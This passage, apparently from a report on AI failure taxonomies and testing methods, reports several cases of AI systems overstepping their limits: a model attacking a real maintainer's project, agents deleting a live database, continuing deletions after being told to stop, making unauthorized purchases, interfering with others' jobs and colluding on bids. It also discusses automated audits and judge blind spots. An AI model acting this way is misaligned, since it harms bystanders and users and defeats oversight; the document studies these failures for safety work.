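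If the model thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its error was a mistake about the situation. If it knew the maintainer was a real bystander, the attack looks more like a violation. According to the technical report, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws lessons about model behaviour and oversight. A written ethics exam would have been a weak safeguard, since a model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it, as in the potemkin experiments.

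Human examiners would probably never have run this test on purpose. They remove an unsolvable question as soon as they find it, because it doesn't measure what a candidate knows. They also expect a candidate who can't solve a problem to leave it blank or, at worst, to cheat. Attacking a stranger's project could end a security professional's career, so a test of professional skill can largely rely on the law to deter such attacks.

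Models from more than one developer have shown this behaviour. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was unusually reckless and biased in its reasoning, but could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. Anthropic also found that such reasoning had become less common in its production models over time.

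### Teams of agents and diffusion of responsibility

Some agent failures fit a human category well. One such category is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described it in 1968 after studying how bystanders respond to emergencies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models.

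In the first experiment, either a single agent or a team wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager that divided up the work and eight programmers. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated.

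With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a single agent therefore gave little idea of how a team running on the same model would behave.

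Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than agents working alone to run the finished program on patient data, and less likely to try to fix it when they found that it missed cases. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The advantage fell to four points once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to repair it.

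This calculation has a weakness, because another Claude model labelled the traces after being given the outcome of each run. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the outcomes could still have influenced its labels. The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program, raised the teams' score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Appointing a lead is an ordinary remedy for human teams, but other human remedies, such as group chat and peer review, did not reliably help.

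HFACS covers this failure under crew resource management, as with the crew in the Everglades crash, but the cause may be only partly the same as in people. Bystanders may assume that someone else has already called for help, whereas the agents tended to keep to their assigned part of the work, as their training to follow instructions would lead them to do. An examiner could still adapt the simulator tests that airlines use to assess whole crews, by giving a team of agents a hazard outside every member's assigned part.

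The evidence for diffusion of responsibility was weaker in the news task, where diffusion consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. The study also tested only Claude models, and it treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. A team that missed more sepsis cases usually spent less money, which was one of its two goals.

The agents in those teams shared a task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each worked for a different person, using 77 scenarios and models from three companies. In one setting, four to 16 researchers each had an agent that ran computing jobs from a shared overnight budget. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

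As groups grew from four to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The larger groups had different scenarios, so group size may not explain the whole drop. But adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams' results at every size, which suggests that no agent had been taking responsibility for the shared budget.

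A single agent that serves everyone also has the advantage of having all the information in one place. In a simulated clinic, however, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time when the facts about them arrived over several calls. One agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of those cases, so missing information was often not the main problem. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call raised the teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent reached 84.3% without those instructions.

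Some agents overstepped instead of holding back. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled back others' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so an examiner who looked only at total output would have preferred the agents that interfered.

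## Building failure categories from incidents and traces

Roig read one model's traces without a list of errors to look for, and so noticed that it guessed the names of database tables. Other researchers have applied the same approach to hundreds of incidents and thousands of traces. Norman had already built his categories of human slips from collected cases. When the cases are failures of AI systems, a failure that recurs gets a category even if no person has ever failed that way.

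### From cases to categories

Suppose a hospital wants to know how its appointment-booking agent fails. Staff gather complaints and traces, and two people read a sample. They describe each failure in their own words instead of choosing from a list, a step known as open coding. They might write "booked a slot the clinic had closed" or "told the patient the booking had gone through when it hadn't".

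The two readers then group similar descriptions. A group called "false confirmation" may mix cases where the booking system returned an error with cases where the agent never contacted it. These need different repairs, so the readers split the group. They merge groups that describe the same failure from different angles. They then write a codebook that defines each remaining category and gives rules for borderline cases.

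Two coders then independently apply the codebook to the same cases. If they often disagree, the team rewrites the definitions and tries again. The team stops at saturation, when new cases no longer require new categories, although a rare category may still be missing.

Teams usually report the coders' agreement as Cohen's kappa, the statistic that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare errors:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

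Here pₒ is the coders' observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two coders each assign "false confirmation" to 10 of 100 cases, and they choose eight of the same cases. They agree on those eight and on the 88 that neither chose, so pₒ is 0.96. But pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, because both coders answer "no" most of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.78.

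A high kappa shows that two people can apply the definitions in the same way, but they could agree perfectly on a category that doesn't correspond to a real cause.

### A study of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this method to study failures between AI agents and the people who use or encounter them. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They drew on two public collections of reported incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records).

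They searched these 3,754 records for 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. They then checked each record against the news reports it linked to and excluded 255, leaving 695 incidents. Of the excluded records, 135 did not involve a deployed agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a problem that had arisen elsewhere, for example in a dispute over training data. Two of the researchers had tested the screening rules by separately judging the same 50 records, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85.

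The same two researchers wrote free-form descriptions of 200 randomly chosen incidents. They sorted the descriptions into three stages, adapted from older design guidelines for human-AI interaction, and revised the categories within each stage over more than 16 rounds. They separated failures that left no time to react from failures that continued after someone tried to stop them. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent kept deleting a woman's emails after she repeatedly told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to end the program. A faster stop button would have helped only in the second incident.

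The team also merged categories. It moved cases where users could not tell what an agent could access into "boundary violation", because in those cases too the agent had gone beyond what users thought they had allowed.

The final codebook has 12 failure modes, and one incident can fall under several. In the table, low autonomy means a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and high autonomy means the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or watched.

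| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
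| When wrong | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

Two coders independently labelled 139 of the incidents. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for the level of autonomy. The figures for rare modes are based on few cases. Intervention or handoff failure appears in 6% of the incidents, so the 139 probably included about eight cases of it. If each coder had found eight and they had agreed on seven, kappa would have been 0.87 instead of 1.

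All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, though in different forms. At low autonomy, a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, a journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both are boundary violations, but the student could discard the image, while the journalist's card had already been charged.

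This result partly follows from how the team built the categories. About 65% of the incidents involved systems with low autonomy, and definitions based mainly on those could be broad enough to cover the rest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, in a collection that runs from 2016 to 2026, so part of the contrast is between older and newer products.

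The team screened a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not retrieved and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted an existing failure mode. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones. The check suggests that no common failure mode is missing from the list, although the people who judged the fit had also written the definitions.

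Unlike Reason's categories, these modes don't depend on what the agent intended. To classify the Replit database deletion as a lapse, a mistake or a violation, an investigator has to know what the agent was trying to do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues relied only on what the news reports showed, so they could use the deletion as an example of insufficient control without determining its cause. That makes the coding more reliable, but one mode can contain failures with quite different causes.

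### Comparing cases with a pre-AI baseline

Coding cases shows how systems fail, but identifying which failures are new requires comparing them with a catalogue that predates the technology. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for privacy in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, using a taxonomy that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006. They examined 321 incidents, nearly all of which the AIAAIC repository had labelled as privacy issues, and asked what AI had changed in each.

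They counted a risk as created by AI if the technology made it possible, as with deepfake pornography. They counted it as exacerbated if it had another root cause but AI increased its scale, scope, frequency or intensity. For example, face recognition encourages more surveillance because it needs large amounts of training data. In the remaining cases AI had changed nothing important, as when people uploaded videos of themselves to have their movements analysed.

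AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 of the 321 incidents (93%), yet only one of the 12 categories in the resulting taxonomy was not already in Solove's. That category covers systems that infer traits such as sexual orientation from a person's face or voice. Lee and colleagues named it after phrenology and physiognomy, the old practices of reading character from the skull and the face, so even this category has a human precedent and was new only relative to Solove's list.

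Two coders separately classified 65 of the incidents by type of risk, with an average kappa of 0.94. They then discussed each incident to decide whether AI had created or exacerbated the risk. That judgment matters most here, and the study doesn't show whether coders working alone would agree on it.

An examiner could repeat the exercise with HFACS or Reason's scheme as the baseline. Missing a ramp closure sign would count as unchanged, since drivers miss signs too. The nine-second deletion would count as exacerbated, because engineers also delete databases by accident, but rarely so fast that nobody can react. If a model can add 50-digit numbers but fails on "Add 3913 and 92", that failure would count as created by AI.

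Almost any failure can fit a broad human category, as Waymo's school-bus fault fit Reason's "mistake". The examiner should therefore also ask whether a test for the human version would trigger the failure. Such a test may not trigger a failure even when it fits the category. Lee and colleagues could place 11 of their 12 categories in Solove's taxonomy, even though AI had changed the risk in most of the incidents.

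None of the studies in this section compares its cases with a taxonomy of human error, so the share of AI failures without a human precedent is still unmeasured. That share determines how much a test built from human errors misses.

### MAST and its successors

News reports rarely show what an agent did at each step, but traces do. The best-known catalogue built from traces is the 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the work.

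MAST's failure modes come from runs in which a team of LLM agents did not achieve its goal. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and agreed with a kappa of 0.88. The paper also introduces an LLM labeller for larger numbers of traces. The published frequencies of the modes cover 1,642 traces, about 110 times as many as the annotators labelled to measure their agreement.

Many of the failure modes, such as withholding information, ignoring a colleague's input or stopping too early, are familiar from human teams. Others, such as a conversation that unexpectedly resets, have no obvious human counterpart.

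The agents in MAST's systems share a task and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that represent different people or organisations and can't see each other's files. It derives 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs and compares each with the closest mode in MAST. It classifies five as the same, six as more acute versions of a MAST mode, two as changed in meaning and seven as having no equivalent.

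One of those seven is an agent's false belief that it lacks an ability. In one run, the only agent with internet access had to find out who won the 2026 football World Cup. Its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, so it told the others that it had no access. In another run, an agent tried an ordinary shell command instead and found the answer. Teammates made the error worse, because no agent in any of the runs checked another's factual claim against a source.

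Another of the seven is collusion, where agents for rival buyers agreed which of them would bid. The scenario's instructions had encouraged this, and some of the agents refused on the grounds that it was bid rigging. People have long rigged bids too, and there are laws against it. A failure can be missing from an earlier AI catalogue and still be one that people commit, so comparing failures with MAST can't replace comparing them with a human catalogue.

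### Machines that derive the categories

Reading traces by hand is slow, and several teams now have LLMs do part of it. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined agents that search the web to answer hard questions. Three models, now a generation or more old, each attempted 465 tasks in each of two agent programs, which produced 2,790 traces. The researchers divided each trace into stretches of work, each with a single aim. LLMs flagged stretches that might contain errors, and seven human experts, who each spent over 300 hours on the project, checked them.

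Three LLMs then explained in their own words why each of these stretches was wrong. Cleaning left 4,631 short reasons, which the team shuffled and divided into 58 batches. An LLM process reduced each batch to ten error types, then merged the types over three rounds into a single draft list. The researchers edited the draft by hand into 18 faults in six families. For instance, they combined "unsupported claim" and "final conclusion without support", but treated failing to check a source and using the wrong one as separate faults.

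In one of the traces, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final before checking all the clues. One clue was about the year the loser turned professional, but the agent looked up the winner's year and treated the clue as satisfied. A grader who saw only the final answer would have recorded one error, but the annotators marked four, starting with the hasty choice of match.

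Of the runs that ended with a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one error. MAST's developers started from failed runs, so they would not have seen errors like these.

AdaMAST, described in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026), derives a separate list of failure modes for each agent system without human labelling. It fixes only three headings, for failures of the whole system, of a particular role and of a subject area. An LLM proposes failure modes under each heading, keeps those that the traces support and removes duplicates. Four LLM annotators then label five unused traces at a time. If their average agreement (kappa) is below 0.75, the program revises the list and tries again, for up to five rounds.

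The lists differed greatly between subjects. Across six subjects, from competitive programming to a simulated marketplace, pairs of lists shared an average of 14% of their combined entries. A list for science questions included violations of physical laws, which would be unlikely to appear in a general catalogue of agent failures.

High kappa among LLM annotators is weak evidence that a failure list is good, since different models often make the same errors. Cemri and colleagues accept that meeting their threshold shows only that a list can be applied consistently, so they also compared LLM labels with human ones. Four experts had already labelled 117 traces using a hand-made list of 20 error types. A panel of LLMs relabelled the traces with that list and then with AdaMAST's. The panel's agreement with the experts on broad areas of failure was 0.52 with the hand-made list and 0.68 with AdaMAST's.

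The lists also helped a coding agent check its own work. With AdaMAST's list, the agent solved 70% of 50 software problems, compared with 60% when it wrote free-form criticism of itself. With MAST's general list it solved 68%, or one problem fewer. In another setup, AdaMAST's list led by 70.7% to 67.3% over three runs. A list made for one system can help, but in these tests a good general list provided much of the benefit.

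### Discovery or label?

A new category may describe a fact about the system or only be a convenient name. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that discussions of AI errors often treat as one.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure event | An agent queries "orders" when the table is called "enterprise_orders" |
| Researchers' category | Acting without checking first |
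| Hidden failure mode | Whatever in the model makes it guess instead of looking |
| Remedy | An instruction to look up the database's structure |

Researchers can observe events and count their own categories, but they can't directly observe the underlying failure modes. Arbuzov and colleagues treat the categories as a noisy proxy for those modes and note that nobody has independently measured how well the two match. Cemri and colleagues deny that there is a true list to find.

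The number of categories depends on the researchers. Published lists usually have between 8 and 20, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. In the study of research agents, the merging process had to produce between 12 and 18 types, so the final count of 18 is weak evidence of how many ways such agents fail.

A category can also cover many failures without explaining any of them. Arbuzov and colleagues cite research in which two error types accounted for 86% of failures on a programming benchmark. One was AssertionError, which generally means that the program ran but failed a test, not why it failed. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a review of how researchers analyse text with LLMs, likewise places MAST among studies that describe patterns without offering an interpretive explanation.

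A failure category seems more likely to describe a real pattern when it predicts something its authors didn't use to define it. For example, Roig's instruction to start by looking up the database's structure eliminated one model's failures on a task, which suggests those failures shared a cause. The ring attack on KataGo is stronger evidence of a real pattern, because people who understood the weakness could use it to beat other Go programs.

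However, remedies don't match categories one to one. Giving a model a tool that runs Python code can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and dates, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the category had the right boundaries. This may not matter much to a developer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues split categories when users could have responded differently, and AdaMAST's three headings correspond to different places to make a repair. Predicting failures in a system nobody has tested yet depends more on finding the real cause.

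### What the records and the labellers distort

Incident collections contain what journalists chose to report. Severe harm, consumer products and stories in English are probably overrepresented, while failures that a company caught internally or that nobody noticed are mostly absent. For example, journalists would never have reported the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant. The collections also differ in which incidents they include. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both collections that Wang, Zhu and colleagues used. Counts from these collections therefore can't show how often each failure mode occurs in use.

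Traces don't depend on what journalists choose to report, but they cover only the tasks that researchers set. If an agent is given only research questions, its traces can't show how it fails at other tasks, such as buying eggs.

Coders can also reintroduce human categories. A coder who knows the word "anchoring" from psychology will readily apply it to an agent that sticks to its first guess, and one of the 18 faults of research agents is called overanchoring. The name may fit the behaviour but suggest the wrong cause. LLM labellers have the same problem, because they learned to describe errors from text that people wrote, mostly about people.

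Checking machine-made categories against human experts adds to the problem. AdaMAST's list scored well because it led to labels that experts recognised, so a real failure mode unfamiliar to them would have lowered its score.

LLMs can also label failures unreliably. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, reports that LLM judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they have the same inputs and definitions. Cemri and colleagues found that models were less accurate at predicting whether a run had succeeded when they had to go through the list of failure modes one by one, because they then expected failure even in successful runs.

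One precaution is to have some coders describe the failures before they see any existing list. Another is to keep cases that fit no category in a separate file instead of forcing them into the nearest one. Even then, coders can only classify failures that have already happened and been recorded.

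## Searching for failures nobody has yet recorded

Testers have to cause a failure themselves to find it before it happens in use. The adversary that beat KataGo did this for Go. Researchers have also developed more general searches that don't start from a list of known mistakes.

### Relations that must hold between two answers

To mark a test, an examiner normally needs to know the right answers. Metamorphic testing, which software engineers introduced in 1998, avoids this need by comparing the answers a system gives for related inputs. A program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x, so a tester who sees two different results knows, without calculating the square, that at least one is wrong.

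CheckList (2020) was an early use of related ideas on language models. According to *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), it tested particular abilities with questions built from templates or made by altering existing ones.

The tester starts with unlabelled inputs and a metamorphic relation, which has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are related by Rᵢ, the system's outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related by Rₒ. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, the two answers must match. The tester takes an input x₁, alters it to make x₂, runs the system on both, and counts the pairs whose outputs violate Rₒ.

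Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers. They ran 561,267 tests of 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all now old models. The models violated the relations in 18% of the tests on average, with rates from 0% to 80% depending on the relation. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that it was an open question whether one sentence followed from another, but changed its answer when the text was paraphrased.

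Many violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. For example, an automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and a model has not clearly failed if it doesn't recognise that word. Other false alarms came from the software that compared the answers, which could treat "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both were true.

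The violations also depended partly on chance. When the team reran all 99,099 of them nine more times, only 28% recurred every time, and about 38% appeared in half the runs or fewer. Cho and colleagues conclude that this inconsistency is not a major concern, but a developer trying to repair a fault would want to start with the violations that recur.

These tests mainly miss consistent errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer to both versions of a question, the relation holds and the test passes. Cho and colleagues could measure how many errors the tests missed because the four sets of questions came with correct answers. On reading-comprehension questions, the model's first answer was wrong in about 24% of the tests, and the tests caught only about one in eight of those errors. In about 11% of all tests, the first answer was right but the model violated the relation, probably because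 the second answer was wrong, though some of these violations were also false alarms.

A tester can find a mistake without foreseeing it, but first has to think of a change to the input that shouldn't matter. One relation in the catalogue reverses upper and lower case, which would expose the invented machine that rejects haikus in capitals. A tester who never thought of capitals would miss that failure. An LLM can propose relations too, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that some will sound plausible yet be logically invalid. It also describes a trade-off in which weak relations miss important failures and strong ones raise false alarms.

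All 36 relations came from published work, so the violations were new cases of sensitivities that people had already thought to test. A violation also doesn't identify its cause. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, points out that a failed software test leads to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a violation may lie in billions of model parameters.

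### Groups of inputs with unusually high error

A system that is right 95% of the time may be wrong on a third of the pictures of a particular kind. Researchers call such a group an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and whose members are similar enough for someone to interpret what they share.

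Domino (2022) is one of the early methods for finding these groups. According to *HiBug2* (2025), these methods turn each picture the model got wrong into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. They cluster the embeddings, and then a human expert or a captioning model describes each cluster. Some methods take the embeddings from the model under test, and others take them from a separate model.

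The search starts with labelled examples the model did not train on, since a model makes few errors on its training data. It produces a list of described groups of examples, with the error rate for each. *VISLIX* (2025) describes an object recognition error involving barrels in a motorcycle's sidecar. The sidecar probably caused the error, and nobody compiling a list of likely mistakes would have thought of it.

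Some groups will have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model errs at random on 5% of 10,000 pictures, and a tester divides them into 500 groups of 20. About eight groups would have an error rate of 20% or more, even though no group is harder than any other. The tester therefore has to try new pictures of the same kind before concluding that the weakness is real. *GH-ESD* (2025) reduces the dependence on sharp group boundaries by scoring how strongly each picture fits a proposed description, then checking whether errors rise with the score.

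*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) clustered the failures of language models. Embeddings of the questions alone would mostly have grouped the failures by topic, so the researchers added an LLM's description of what had gone wrong in each answer. For four models, failures on existing benchmarks formed two to six clusters, with an average of 25 to 114 failures in each. For five models, the reported noise rate among failures from new tests, apparently the share that fitted no cluster, was 32% to 51%.

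Discarding those failures makes the remaining clusters cleaner but could remove what the tester is looking for, since a failure that appears once in the data may be common in use. The method also can't find weaknesses on kinds of input missing from the data, so ordinary Go games would not have revealed KataGo's weakness involving rings.

Human expectations enter through labels and descriptions, and often through embeddings. If the embedding model learned similarity from captioned pictures, it will place pictures close together when people would describe them alike. Failures caused by faint pixel patterns could then be scattered across many clusters. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters errors by the concepts the model gets wrong, which makes the groups easier to interpret but limits them to the available concepts. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm which examples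 belong to a group, so it will probably miss patterns that person can't recognise.

### AI systems that invent tests

Another approach is to have one AI system make up tasks for another. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) calls the first model the scientist and the second the subject. The search starts from an archive of a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. The scientist reads a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a way of scoring answers. It discards any proposal that is too similar to earlier tasks. Otherwise, the subject attempts the new tasks several times, and the program files the result as an ability or a failure. Finally, the scientist writes a report on its findings.

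With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end. In one failure, GPT-4o had to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but did not replace "dog". When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as scientist instead, it produced 2,873 tasks, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo.

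People judged 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgments (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect), but were somewhat lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks. Lu and colleagues highlight one task as a success that shows surprising spatial ability, but the puzzle was contradictory and GPT-4o's answer was wrong. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its front, side and top views. On the most natural reading, the front view makes the object seven units tall and the side view makes it five. GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid, which would look like a triangle from the front, not the square with a triangle on top that the puzzle described.

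The search also found the small model Llama 3 8B looping on a logic puzzle until it ran out of space, though Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such failures were already known in small models.

ProbeLLM spends more of its effort where failures are likely. It starts from benchmark questions and either moves to a new topic or varies a question that has already led to failures. To choose which question to develop, it gives each candidate v the score

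p(v) + β√(log N(u) / N(v)),

where p(v) is the share of its variations that the model failed, N(v) is how often the search has developed it, N(u) is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much the search favours neglected questions. Suppose β is 0.5 and N(u) is 100. A question with 12 failures in 30 variations scores about 0.60, while one with a single failure in five scores 0.68, so the search tries the neglected question next. If that question reaches ten variations with only two failures, its score falls to about 0.54 and the search returns to the other.

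Each test cost less than $0.10. On the four models used to compare the search with existing benchmarks, the search found 10 to 19 clusters of failures, while the benchmarks found two to six. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the search and the benchmarks, few clusters contained both. This is evidence that the benchmarks had missed failures, but not necessarily that the search found new failure modes. ProbeLLM is designed to move to topics it has not covered, and the same kind of error on two topics may form two clusters. It also uses only questions with answers it can verify, which excludes most advice and open-ended writing.

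### Testing whether an agent's error recurs

Tests for agents are harder to invent because an agent needs a working environment as well as a question. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 22 combinations of models and agent programs, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. An LLM turns a benchmark task into a new one with its own files, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. The program must pass the reference solution and fail an agent that does nothing. Another LLM then reviews the task for loopholes and missing instructions.

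Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, the first, purely mechanical check rejected 349 and the reviewer rejected another 638, so about two-thirds were unfit to use. The most common defect, present in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that let the agent pass without doing the intended work. Without such a review, a search would record many faults in its own tests as failures or successes of the agent.

When an agent fails a valid test, an LLM proposes a cause. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the proposed cause but change the setting. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the answer in another format. ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's general behaviour only if there are at least three siblings and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them.

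Only 20 of the 94 explanations that the researchers tested on at least three siblings met the standard, while 26 recurred less often and 48 never recurred. Someone who reads a single trace can easily find a convincing cause that turns out to be specific to one task. Some of the explanations that failed may still be correct, because a sibling can be easier than the original or fail to reproduce the real trigger.

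The search collected 1,244 failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. The failures fell into 565 groups, averaging about two failures each, so many of the descriptions rest on very few cases. Two people checked 30 failures against the descriptions. They accepted the assigned description in 90% of cases and correctly rejected a similar but wrong one in 83%. This shows that the descriptions are fairly specific, though 30 cases are too few to find rare problems with them.

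The detail can still help a developer. In a comparison using 961 of the failures, 264 fell under "incomplete work" in a conventional list of eight categories. ProbeAgent spread those 264 over 163 groups. Some agents kept planning a tool call without making it, while others went on researching until the run ended and never wrote the file. These two problems need different fixes, even though stopping short of the goal is a familiar failure in people and appears in earlier catalogues of agent errors.

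### Automated audits of behaviour

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for bad conduct more than for wrong answers. Researchers briefly describe a scenario, and an auditor model plays the users and tools in a long conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. Petri's first trial covered 14 models and found deception and whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

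Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic. In May 2026 Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and version 3.0 separated the auditor from the model under test so researchers can adjust each one separately. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessments of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

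This method depends more on human expectations than the other searches do. Researchers write the scenarios, and the judge scores conduct that people already have names for, such as lying or flattery. The auditor can reach situations its instructions didn't mention, but if the judge has no score for what happens there, someone reading the transcript has to notice it.

The results also depend on how researchers set up the auditor and the judge. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor brings out can depend on the context it receives. Three judge models scored the same conversations for harmful compliance, flattery and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing the intended task). Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. Two of the judges ranked the conversations very similarly, with correlations of about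 0.9, but both could still be wrong because models can share blind spots.

Human checks of judges' verdicts cover few transcripts. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), one annotator reviewed 30 transcripts, ten for each of three narrow judges, without seeing the verdicts. One judge agreed with the annotator on seven of its ten transcripts. The paper attributes the disagreement to the annotator misreading the scoring rules. That may be correct, but a check can't reveal a judge's errors if researchers resolve every disagreement in the judge's favour. The paper also acknowledges that ten transcripts per judge are only enough to detect a badly miscalibrated judge.

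### Looking inside the model

The searches described so far find a failure only when a model does something wrong. Researchers can also look for signs of unwanted behaviour in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. A single model contains too much to inspect, so they often compare two models and examine only the differences, a method called model diffing.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models built by different companies. They fed the same text to two models and recorded 100 million matching pairs of activations. They then trained a small network to rebuild each model's activations from a dictionary of features, which are patterns that often correspond to a concept. The models shared part of the dictionary, and each also had a part of its own. An LLM described the features, and the researchers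 selected those whose descriptions sounded concerning. They amplified or suppressed each selected feature while the model ran to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

Researchers found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. Suppressing it made the model discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do. They also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

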